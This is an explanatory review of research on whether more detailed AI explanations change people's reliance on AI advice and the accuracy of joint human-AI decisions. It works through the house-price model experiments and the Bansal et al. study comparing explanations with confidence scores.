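# Does More Detailed Explanation Change How People Engage with AI and How Well They Perform Together?

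## What is varied and what is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives an answer and a person makes the final decision. Lenders, doctors and judges use such systems, as does anyone who asks a chatbot whether a news story is true. Many of these systems also show a reason for the answer. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people, has produced many methods for generating such explanations, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how these explanations affect readers.

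Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's file, an AI's answer ("will repay") and the text "steady income for six years, no missed payments." The officer must accept or reject the answer. The *explanation* is whatever the system shows with its answer to indicate why it gave that answer or why the officer should believe it. *Explanation detail* is the amount of explanatory information, such as two facts from the file or ten, or one sentence or a page. *Explanation type* is the kind of information, such as highlighted words, a written paragraph, similar past applicants, supporting documents, or arguments for and against. If the system is a language model, the technology behind chatbots, it may also show its *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer.

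The remaining terms concern the officer. *Engagement* is how much attention and thought the officer gives to the AI's output. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the AI's answer or, where the answers are numbers, moving one's own answer towards it. *Trust* is an attitude towards the AI. *Overreliance* means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Discrimination*, used here in a statistical sense rather than to mean unfair lending, is how well the officer tells the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. *Joint performance* is how well the officer and AI do on the task together, usually measured by the accuracy of the final decisions. *Augmentation* means the officer does better with the AI than without it. *Complementary performance*, which some papers call synergy, means the two together do better than either alone.

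### Amount and type

Making an explanation longer nearly always changes its content too. An extra sentence on a loan officer's screen adds a fact, a caveat or a repetition. If officers make better decisions after a fact is added, either the fact or the extra length may have helped.

A longer answer can contain more facts, more explanation or more padding, and there is no reason to expect readers to treat these alike. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorted the text of language model responses by kind and found that about 21% was additional information, 11.5% explanation, 18% irrelevant material and 5% conversational phrases. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which language models judged pairs of responses. One analysis attributed the success of longer responses mainly to the extra information they contained. Other work in the same summary found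 that automatic scoring models gave longer responses higher marks even when the added text did not help, so length alone can influence ratings, at least those given by machine judges.

Models tend to write longer reasoning traces on attempts where they struggle. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that this makes the raw correlation between trace length and accuracy negative. To avoid this problem, the researchers paired short and long traces in which the same model followed the same plan on the same question. The study involved no readers, but the same problem would affect an experiment that gave some people naturally long traces and others naturally short ones, because the long traces would come disproportionately from attempts where the AI struggled.

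A study can isolate the effect of detail by varying only the amount of information and keeping the cases, the AI's answers and the kind of information the same. To isolate the effect of type, it can compare different kinds of information at roughly equal length. Changing both at once is a reasonable way to choose between two products, but it doesn't show which change mattered.

### Designs and baselines

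In a between-subjects experiment, researchers assign each participant at random to one version of the screen. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant works with every version, usually in varying order. Within-subjects designs need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill cancel out. However, they can suffer from carry-over, where seeing one version affects how a participant works with the next. For example, an officer who has just read ten detailed explanations may know what to look for in the short ones.

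Researchers must also decide when to show the AI's answer. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish two procedures. In the sequential procedure, people answer alone, see the AI's advice and may then revise their answer. In the concurrent procedure, they see the case and the advice together. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty used the sequential procedure and four used the concurrent one; some of those four were in papers that used both.

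When participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, the researcher can see whether the AI changed their minds. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to their initial guess. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the earlier experiments, adds that answering first makes people deliberate more about their own decision, so the procedure itself changes how they engage. An explanation tested this way may therefore look less dangerous than it would in an office where people see the AI's answer and the case file together.

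The effect of an explanation also depends on what the researchers compare it with, and three baselines are common.

In the **no AI** condition, people do the task alone. Comparing them with people who get an AI's answer and explanation shows whether the two together improve performance, but not whether the explanation contributed. If officers are right 65% of the time alone and 78% of the time with an explained answer, the answer without the explanation might have produced the entire gain.

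When the baseline is the **AI's answer only**, any difference comes from what the system added to the answer. A claim about explanations needs at least this comparison. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of the explanation within a single decision by revealing the material in stages. An answer-only baseline cannot show whether people needed reasons or whether any extra hint about the answer's reliability would have worked as well.

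The third baseline is the **AI's answer with its confidence**, such as "85% sure". Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, writes that confidence does not directly explain how or why a model reached a prediction, but helps people decide whether to rely on it. If people perform better with a paragraph of reasons than with the bare answer, but only as well as they do with the percentage, the experiment gives no evidence that the reasons did more than a number could. Outperforming this baseline shows little if the confidence figure is inaccurate, for example when a model is right on 60% of the cases where it reports 85% confidence. Without a no-AI group, the experiment also cannot show whether people gained from the AI at all.

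### Measuring engagement

Time is the easiest measure to collect, because the computer logs how long each person spends on a case. The log doesn't show whether the person was reading carefully, confused or on the phone. More time also doesn't imply a better decision. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were less accurate on them.

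Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long, so it can show that they looked at the explanation but not that they understood it. Clicks are useful when the explanation sits behind a button, because opening it is a deliberate act, but they reveal little when the text is already in view. A test of later learning comes closer to measuring thought. Researchers take the AI away and give people new cases, or ask what they remember. But a person can think hard about one applicant without learning anything that helps with the next.

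Some experiments measure engagement by asking people about it. The questionnaire in *Beyond Recommender* (2024) included the statement "I am engaged in the decision-making task with the AI model." Such ratings record how engaged people feel. The larger problem, which Raees and Papangelis complain about, is that studies introduce methods for increasing engagement and then barely measure how people engage with them.

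### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. These ratings describe trust in the system as a whole, but people rely on it or overrule it case by case. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. For example, an officer with forty files to clear by noon may accept answers from a system they distrust, while an officer who trusts the system may still overrule it because they know the applicant's employer is about to close.

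In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, trust in the AI was loosely related to following its advice. People who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following the advice. One participant reported having to check the system's claims because they distrusted it, so low trust can go with close engagement.

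Asking people about reliance directly does not solve this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measured "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use a system for later decisions, and distinguished it from actual acceptance of advice. Records of real chatbot conversations show what users type next but mostly leave out what they believe and later decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes.

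More basically, even if trust and reliance rose and fell together exactly, a trust rating would not show which answers were wrong. If an explanation raises trust, people may be accepting more good advice, more bad advice or both.

### From acceptance to joint accuracy

Two simple measures of reliance have the same limitation. Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, and switching is the share in which the person changes their first answer after seeing the AI's. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight measured agreement and eight measured switching. Thirteen measured overreliance, eight measured underreliance, and sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions.

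Overreliance has competing definitions. If an officer wrongly judges an applicant safe and the AI then makes the same mistake, the older definition counts the officer's final answer as overreliance because it matches the AI's wrong answer, even though the AI may have had no influence on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that reliance can't be inferred when the person and the AI agreed from the start, and counts overreliance only when a person abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, likewise define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. Of the 22 experiments reviewed, ten used the older definition and ten considered only initial disagreements, so two published overreliance rates may not count the same cases.

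For a yes/no task, joint accuracy follows from acceptance by simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Then

joint accuracy = *a* × P(accept | AI right) + (1 − *a*) × P(reject | AI wrong),

where P(accept | AI right) is the probability that the person accepts the answer on cases where the AI is right. The formula works because rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves only the correct "no". With four possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one still has to find the right one.

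Take an AI that is right 80% of the time, and suppose an experiment produces these acceptance rates:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept when the AI is right | 90% | 96% |
| Accept when the AI is wrong | 60% | 84% |
| Accept overall | 84% | 93.6% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Without the explanation, joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. With it, joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.768 + 0.032 = 0.80. Overreliance rose by 24 points and underreliance fell by only 6, but joint accuracy stayed the same because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones. Discrimination got worse, as the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 30 points to 12. The team does not beat the AI alone, which also scores 80%, in either condition. To beat it, people would have to reject wrong answers at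 more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones. The ratio is exactly four in both conditions (40% to 10% without the explanation and 16% to 4% with it).

Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and the AI is better than chance, their expected accuracy rises steadily as they accept more of its answers, up to the AI's own accuracy. An explanation that merely persuades people to accept more will therefore look helpful. They give the example of an AI that is 70% accurate and two hypothetical explanations that look equally good on accuracy alone, because each raises joint accuracy from 50% to 60%. One cuts overall acceptance from 50% to 30% and makes people choosier. The other lifts acceptance to 90%, and every remaining rejection is a mistake.

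Guo and colleagues formally separate the two sources of error by comparing real participants with an ideal decision-maker who must choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Part of the participants' shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases. They also note that explanations in such studies would not change the ideal decision-maker's choice, because these explanations only rework the case and the AI's answer, which the decision-maker already has. If so, highlights and model weights can help only by compensating for limits in people's attention or inference. A document retrieved from elsewhere, however, may add facts that were not in the case.

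### What participants are paid for

Most experiments use novices rather than professionals such as loan officers. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis. They were often workers recruited online, for whom the main consequence of a decision is the fee. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 papers on human-AI decisions with such workers. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for performance, and eight did not mention pay.

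A flat fee rewards speed, and the fastest way to finish the task is to accept every AI answer. Bonuses can correct this, but many give participants only a weak incentive to check the answers. One scheme in the review paid five dollars to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a participant could expect to earn that bonus without reading any explanations. Another scheme paid 5 cents for a correct decision and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. With the same AI, accepting every answer would earn 3.6 cents a case on average, while flawless checking would earn 5 cents. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, the extra 1.4 cents would justify only about four seconds of studying an explanation.

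It is less clear whether better incentives change the results. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed the influence of pay. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on trust in a model over the small range it tested. So when poorly paid participants ignore a detailed explanation, it may be because the explanation is useless or because the pay is too low to justify the effort of reading it.

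### Effect sizes and null results

Experiments report their outcomes in percentage points, seconds or questionnaire points. To compare results, researchers convert the differences between groups into a common unit, often Hedges' *g*. To calculate *g*, they divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation within the groups (the typical spread between individuals), then apply a small correction because small samples exaggerate the ratio. Suppose 20 people with an explanation average 74% correct, 20 without one average 70%, and the standard deviation in each group is 10 points. The ratio is 0.40 before the correction and 0.39 after it. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

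With so few people, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from −0.23 to 1.02, or from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about ten. Because the interval includes zero, the result is "not significant". The data are still compatible with a large benefit, so they don't show that the explanation had no effect. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from 0.20 to 0.60, and the result would be significant.

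The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, though this varied widely. An experiment of that size, split evenly between four versions of a screen, has about 77 people per group. Comparing two such groups, with one score per person, gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.45 standard deviations and will usually miss one of 0.2. To show that an effect is absent, researchers need more than a non-significant result. They have to state beforehand the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

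Testing whether a long explanation works better than a short one requires comparing the two directly. An experiment may find that the long explanation differs significantly from no explanation while the short one does not. That doesn't establish that the long one is better, because the estimated effects could be as close as 0.35 and 0.30, with only the larger one reaching statistical significance.

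## A house-price model with two inputs or eight

It is hard to change the amount of explanation without also changing the AI's advice, because a model that uses more information usually gives different answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues managed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; published version 2021), using a model that predicts apartment prices. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The AI is a simple formula rather than a language model, so we can see exactly what information each participant had.

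Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Each screen listed eight facts about an apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The house-price model used either two of these facts (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and the screen either showed or hid the model's weights, the dollar amounts attached to each fact. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of the four resulting versions of the screen or to a fifth group with no model.

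### The formula on the screen

The two-input model multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the square footage by $1,000, added the results and subtracted $260,000. The eight-input model did the same and then made six more adjustments. The table shows both calculations for a one-bedroom apartment that had sold for $925,000.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | $350,000 each | +$350,000 |
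| Square feet | 925 | $1,000 each | +$925,000 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −$260,000 |
| **Two-input prediction** | | | **$1,015,000** |
| Bedrooms | 1 | $90,000 each | +$90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −$25,000 each | −$75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −$200 each | −$16,000 |
| Maintenance fee | $954 | −$110 per dollar | −$104,940 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.173 | $100,000 per mile | +$17,300 |
| Miles to a school | 0.312 | $100,000 per mile | +$31,200 |
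| **Eight-input prediction** | | | **$957,560** |

The screen rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000, so participants saw $1.0 million either way. The researchers chose apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed, with one exception described below. The two models were also almost equally accurate overall, each explaining 82% of the variation in prices. Because only the presentation differed, better or worse advice could not explain any difference in how people behaved with the two models.

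The six extra inputs added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, so the experiment could reveal harm from extra detail more easily than benefit. The extra weights also differed in kind from the first two. An additional room or a higher maintenance fee lowered the predicted price, while a longer walk to the subway raised it. A participant who distrusted the eight-input model may have objected to one of these weights rather than to the number of weights.

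Participants first practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction, making their own estimate and then learning the sale price. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions much too high.

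The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The third had 1,000 participants and a modified procedure, described below. The table shows the averages for the ten ordinary apartments.

| | Weights shown, 2 inputs | Weights shown, 8 inputs | Weights hidden, 2 inputs | Weights hidden, 8 inputs | No model |
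|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | | |
| Error in guessing the prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | |
| Distance from the prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | |
| Error against the sale price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | | |
| Error in guessing the prediction | $12,000 | $26,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | |
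| Distance from the prediction | $14,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | |
| Error against the sale price | $22,000 | $26,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 | $31,000 |
| **Experiment 3** | | | | | |
| Distance from the prediction | $123,000 | $125,000 | $142,000 | $131,000 | |
| Weight of advice | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | |

### Simulating the model

A standard way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to guess its output. The reasoning is that someone who knows how a model works can predict what it will do. Researchers call a model or explanation *simulatable* if it lets people make these predictions. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes simulation as the most widely used test on real people of whether they understand a model, as opposed to whether they like its explanations.

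When the model had two weights, showing them cut the average guessing error from $206,000 to $132,000 in the first experiment. When it had eight, showing them raised the error from $239,000 to $261,000. The pattern was the same in the second experiment. The researchers compared the version with eight visible weights only with the average of the other three versions, including the one on which people did best. But the harm from showing eight weights rather than hiding them, calculated from the published statistics, is about two standard errors in the first experiment and three in the second, so it is probably real.

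The test is weak here because the weights stayed on the screen while people guessed. With two inputs, anyone willing to do one multiplication, one addition and one subtraction could get within $50,000 of the model's prediction. The average error of $132,000 means many participants did not do the arithmetic, which is not surprising given that they were paid a flat $2.50.

There is some evidence that people learned the simple formula. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments made estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the weights and were applying them to new apartments. This kind of later learning indicates engagement, although here people were learning how the model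 prices apartments, including the ways it gets prices wrong.

People do not necessarily learn to predict a model just because it is linear. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested linear models that classify text by adding up a weight for each word. During training, participants could edit the examples and see how the prediction and explanation changed. When they later predicted the model's output on new texts, they did only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help. A text model has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, far more than anyone can memorise.

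Researchers have since extended simulation tests to language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and other language models to test whether a model's account of its own reasoning helps in predicting its behaviour. Language models are cheaper to use as guessers than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. When this happens, a good score is weak evidence of what a person would learn from the explanation.

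### Following the prediction

On the ten ordinary test apartments, the model's average error was about $180,000, compared with about $237,000 for people using the model and $331,000 for people working alone. This is augmentation without complementary performance, since people did better with the model than without it but would have done better still by copying its answers.

In the first three experiments, people did not follow the two-input model with visible weights significantly more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights (p = 0.50, 0.63 and 0.38), although the researchers had expected them to. People's stated confidence did not match this behaviour in the first experiment, where they rated their confidence in the two-input model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

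That planned comparison changes both factors at once, so it could miss an effect of either one. The published tables also compare visible with hidden weights directly. People who saw weights ended about $12,000 further from the prediction in the first experiment (p = 0.016) but about $12,000 closer to it in the third (p = 0.041).

The third experiment also used a better measure of influence, one that separates people who accepted the advice from those who already had a similar number in mind. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of all twelve apartments before introducing the model, and then asked for revised estimates. *Weight of advice* is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.0 million and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice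 of 0.5. The average was 0.64 for people who saw the model's weights and about 0.58 for those who did not (p = 0.001). Neither the number of inputs nor labelling the model a "human expert" made a clear difference.

These direct comparisons were not among the registered hypotheses, and the changed procedure may explain why the direction reversed. Still, they suggest that "no effect on following" is too strong a summary. Showing the weights slightly changed how much people relied on the model, in a direction that depended on the procedure, but never noticeably improved their final estimates. The only consistent difference in accuracy was that people shown eight weights made the largest errors in both experiments that measured this, by up to about 1% of the average price in the first and 3% in the second.

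### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The most striking result came from an apartment the researchers invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The two-input formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the two surplus bathrooms. Both models showed $1.5 million. Someone who saw the formula could, in principle, immediately see that the surplus bathrooms inflated the price.

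In the first experiment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who did not (p = 0.003). The difference, estimated from the published statistics, was small, at about $37,000 or 0.19 standard deviations. In the second experiment, it was about $7,000 on a prediction of $150,000, or 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the opposite effect in the first experiment, but they preregistered this one as their prediction for the second, which makes the replication more convincing.

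The results were less clear for the other unusual apartment, a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet that had sold for $649,000. It was the exception mentioned above, for which the two-input model predicted $1.2 million and the eight-input model $1.1 million. In both experiments, people who could see the model's weights made larger errors against the true price than people who could not, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how far their estimates were from the prediction. When an estimate lies between the sale price and the prediction, moving away from one means moving towards the other, so larger errors should usually come with estimates closer to the prediction. This apartment is weaker evidence than the invented one because the results did not reliably show that pattern.

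On the real apartment, people with a model did worse than people without one, whichever version they saw. Having the advice at all did harm, separate from any harm the explanation added.

In the third experiment, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared (p = 0.85 for the invented apartment). Everyone there had looked at each apartment and estimated its price before seeing the model.

### Was it information overload?

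Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed that visible weights cause *information overload*, in which numbers on the screen draw visual attention away from the apartment, so people fail to notice its unusual number of bathrooms. They distinguish this competition for attention from strain on working memory. If they are right, people in the third experiment would have avoided the problem because they studied the apartments first.

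The design of the first two experiments allowed another explanation. People made their final estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who saw the two weights guessed more accurately, so their guesses were higher when the model overpriced an apartment. Seeing a higher guess may have raised their final estimate, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step. It used only the two-input model, with its weights shown or hidden. It included two invented apartments, the original and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. When they reached these apartments, half the participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

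| Average estimate | Weights shown | Weights hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million), no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $110,000 |
| 726 sq ft, with message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | none |
| 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million), no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $110,000 |
| 350 sq ft, with message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million | $50,000 |

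Without the message, participants again did worse on both apartments if they could see the weights (p < 0.001), so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole cause. With the message, neither difference was significant, and the researchers concluded that the effect had disappeared.

The data don't establish that conclusion for the smaller apartment. The researchers report no direct test of whether the message reduced the difference between visible and hidden weights. A rough calculation from their averages and test statistics puts the reduction at about 2.5 standard errors for the larger apartment but only 1.4 for the smaller one. The data and code are public, so others can run the exact test.

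Even if the message did remove the effect, overload is only one possible explanation. A visible weight can also justify a prediction. Someone who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 knows where a $1.5 million prediction came from and may accept it, when they might have found it absurd without a reason. Guesses in the first two experiments fit this account. People with hidden weights expected the model to allow for the strange layout and guessed too low a prediction, so the actual one would have surprised them. The red message would help under either account, because it pointed out the problem and asked people to act on it. A message that only highlighted the bathroom count would have better tested whether people had missed it.

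The amount of information is also a problem for the overload account. The fourth experiment showed people little information, just two weights and a fixed adjustment. If quantity were the problem, eight weights should have done clearly more damage than two on the unusual apartments. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on those apartments, so they dropped the eight-input model from the fourth experiment.

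On ordinary apartments, people shown eight weights did worst at guessing the model's prediction, following it and estimating the price. This is the best evidence for overload, but the researchers found it by looking back through the data, and the odd signs of some weights could also explain it. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), a study in which people predicted house prices, salaries and energy use, one participant complained that a model gave too much weight to education for someone with 25 years of work experience. That complaint is about the weight itself, so a shorter list that included the same weight would have provoked it too.

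None of the four experiments measured attention, either by tracking people's eyes or by asking what they had noticed. A later study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), measured mental demand and stress in breast cancer care as explanations became more detailed. It attributes added effort both to excessive detail and to explanations that clash with how users already think about the task. The house-price experiments cannot separate these two causes. They also cannot rule out that people noticed the bathrooms but found it too much trouble to work out a better price, a possibility that experiments on the effort of checking address directly.

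### How far the results reach

The case against visible weights rests on the model's errors on just three unusual apartments across the four experiments. Two of them were invented and so had no true price. The model overpriced all three because they had too many bathrooms. It also made large errors on ordinary apartments, such as undervaluing one three-bedroom apartment by about $560,000, but nothing on the screen would have warned participants of that. The results therefore concern errors that a careful participant could catch from the apartment's details.

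A smaller deviation from the model also doesn't make an estimate good. Even with the red message, people valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million, nearly twice the sale price of the slightly larger two-bathroom apartment. They corrected the model in the right direction, but their estimate was probably still far too high.

The participants were members of the public who used one linear model in one short session for a flat fee. *Comparables XAI* also found that less technical participants struggled to grasp linear factors, so people who work with such models might use the weights better. But explanations can influence professionals too. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran one study with laypeople playing an investment game and another with real-estate professionals estimating listing prices for German apartments. They concluded that explanations showing how much each input mattered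 can change how users make sense of information, and that one possible side effect is noisier decisions.

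## Explanations compared with a confidence score

In the house-price experiments, participants would have done better by copying the model than by combining its answers with their own judgement. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. In another, people predicting others' incomes scored 65% alone and 73% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 75%.

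With an AI this strong, people can become more accurate just by accepting its answers more often. If we assume for simplicity that people's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the AI is right in about 86% of their disagreements about hotel reviews, so accepting every answer is close to the best policy. Under the same assumption, if people score 82% and the AI 84%, the AI is right in only about 54% of disagreements. Accepting every answer then raises people's accuracy by just two percentage points, and to do better they have to notice which answers are wrong.

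Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They wanted complementary performance, because they saw little reason to deploy a team that the AI could outperform alone. They acknowledge that unequal partners can also complement each other if they make different mistakes, but such gains are harder to observe. They also reasoned that explanations that failed where there was plenty of room for improvement would be even less likely to succeed where there was little.

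### Three tasks and six versions of the screen

In two of the tasks, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which the researchers trained further for each task. They then selected reviews and questions on which its accuracy was close to that of unaided people in pilot studies. Each participant saw one version of the screen.

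| Condition | What the screen showed |
|---|---|
| No AI | The review or question |
| Confidence only | The AI's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7% |
| Top answer | The same, plus reasons for the AI's answer |
| Top two answers | The same, plus reasons for the AI's second choice |
| Adaptive | Reasons for the top answer if the AI was confident, and for the top two if it was not |
| Adaptive, expert | The adaptive version with reasons selected or written by a person |

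For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted using LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour around a single case to estimate how much each word affected the AI's answer. A second colour marked words that supported the opposite answer. In the expert version, one of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for each answer.

The LSAT reasons were arguments of one or two sentences. The researchers found no automatic method that produced sensible arguments, so they condensed explanations from a test-preparation book and used them in every version of the LSAT task that included reasons. The book explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style.

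The adaptive version was based on a pilot study with beer reviews. In the pilot, highlighting reasons only for the AI's answer slightly helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Highlighting reasons for both sides reduced the harm. The researchers hoped to keep the help and reduce the harm by showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median, which was about 89% on both review tasks. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above this threshold and 18 of the 25 below it.

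Participants could thus have located seven of the AI's eight mistakes from the confidence score alone. The researchers had helped make the score this useful by correcting its poor calibration and choosing reviews with a wide range of confidence. They chose the reviews this way because the model was more than 99% confident on a large share of the original set.

Every version with reasons also showed the confidence score, so the experiment tests whether reasons add anything to the score, but not whether they could replace it. No version showed the AI's answer alone, so the experiment also cannot show how much the score contributed.

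### Accuracy by task

The study had 1,626 participants, recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, with about 100 per condition in each task. The table gives the main accuracy results. For book reviews and LSAT questions, it gives gains relative to the score of people working alone, because the paper shows the accuracies only in charts.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
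|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone, pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Confidence only vs people alone | 89% vs 82% | 2.2% higher | 20.1% higher |
| Top answer vs confidence only | 88% vs 89% (p = 0.24) | p = 0.22 | p = 0.64 |
| Top two answers vs top answer | p = 0.40 | p = 0.42 | p = 0.68 |
| Adaptive vs confidence only | p = 0.31 | p = 0.28 | p = 0.87 |
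| Adaptive: expert vs AI reasons | p = 0.19 | p = 0.43 | |

In every condition with AI help, people did better than either the AI alone or people working alone. But none of the explanations led to significantly better performance than the confidence score did, and expert explanations did no better than automatic ones.

For beer reviews, the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2.5 to +0.6 percentage points for the effect of top-answer highlights, so a benefit of more than a third of a review out of 50 is unlikely. The LSAT result is probably less precise, because each person answered only 20 questions.

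### How the two shifts cancel

In tasks using beer reviews and LSAT questions, seeing the AI's reasons for its top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, as in the loan-officer example, a small gain in accuracy on the many questions the AI gets right can offset a larger loss on the few it gets wrong.

Bansal and colleagues plot these shifts but don't print most of the values. Whether the shifts cancel out depends on how many cases the AI got right and wrong. Each participant saw 42 beer reviews that the AI classified correctly and eight that it got wrong, so a rise in agreement of about 2 percentage points on the 42 would offset a rise of 10 points on the eight. In the LSAT sample, the AI had 13 right answers and seven wrong ones, so offsetting a 10-point rise in agreement on the wrong answers would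 take a rise of more than 5 points on the right ones.

The book reviews did not follow this pattern, as top-answer highlights improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could spot these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. One participant reported ignoring its advice after it led them to two incorrect answers. The paper's general conclusion, that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, therefore fits two of the three tasks. The evidence on wrong answers also comes from only eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions, because everyone within a task saw the same cases.

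Adaptive explanations changed behaviour as intended. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw reasons for both answers agreed with it less often than people who saw reasons for only one, but they were not significantly more accurate. The researchers point out that someone who doubts the AI must still solve the problem, and that adaptive explanations did not help with mistakes the AI made with high confidence. The second point matters little for the review tasks, which had only one such mistake each. A more likely problem there is that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so people who doubted it indiscriminately would lose more correct answers than they gained.

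### How participants used the AI

After the task, participants described how they had used the information from the AI. In a sample of about 400 answers, 47% described using it as a starting point, 25% using it to check a decision already made, 22% mostly ignoring it, and 6% mostly following it.

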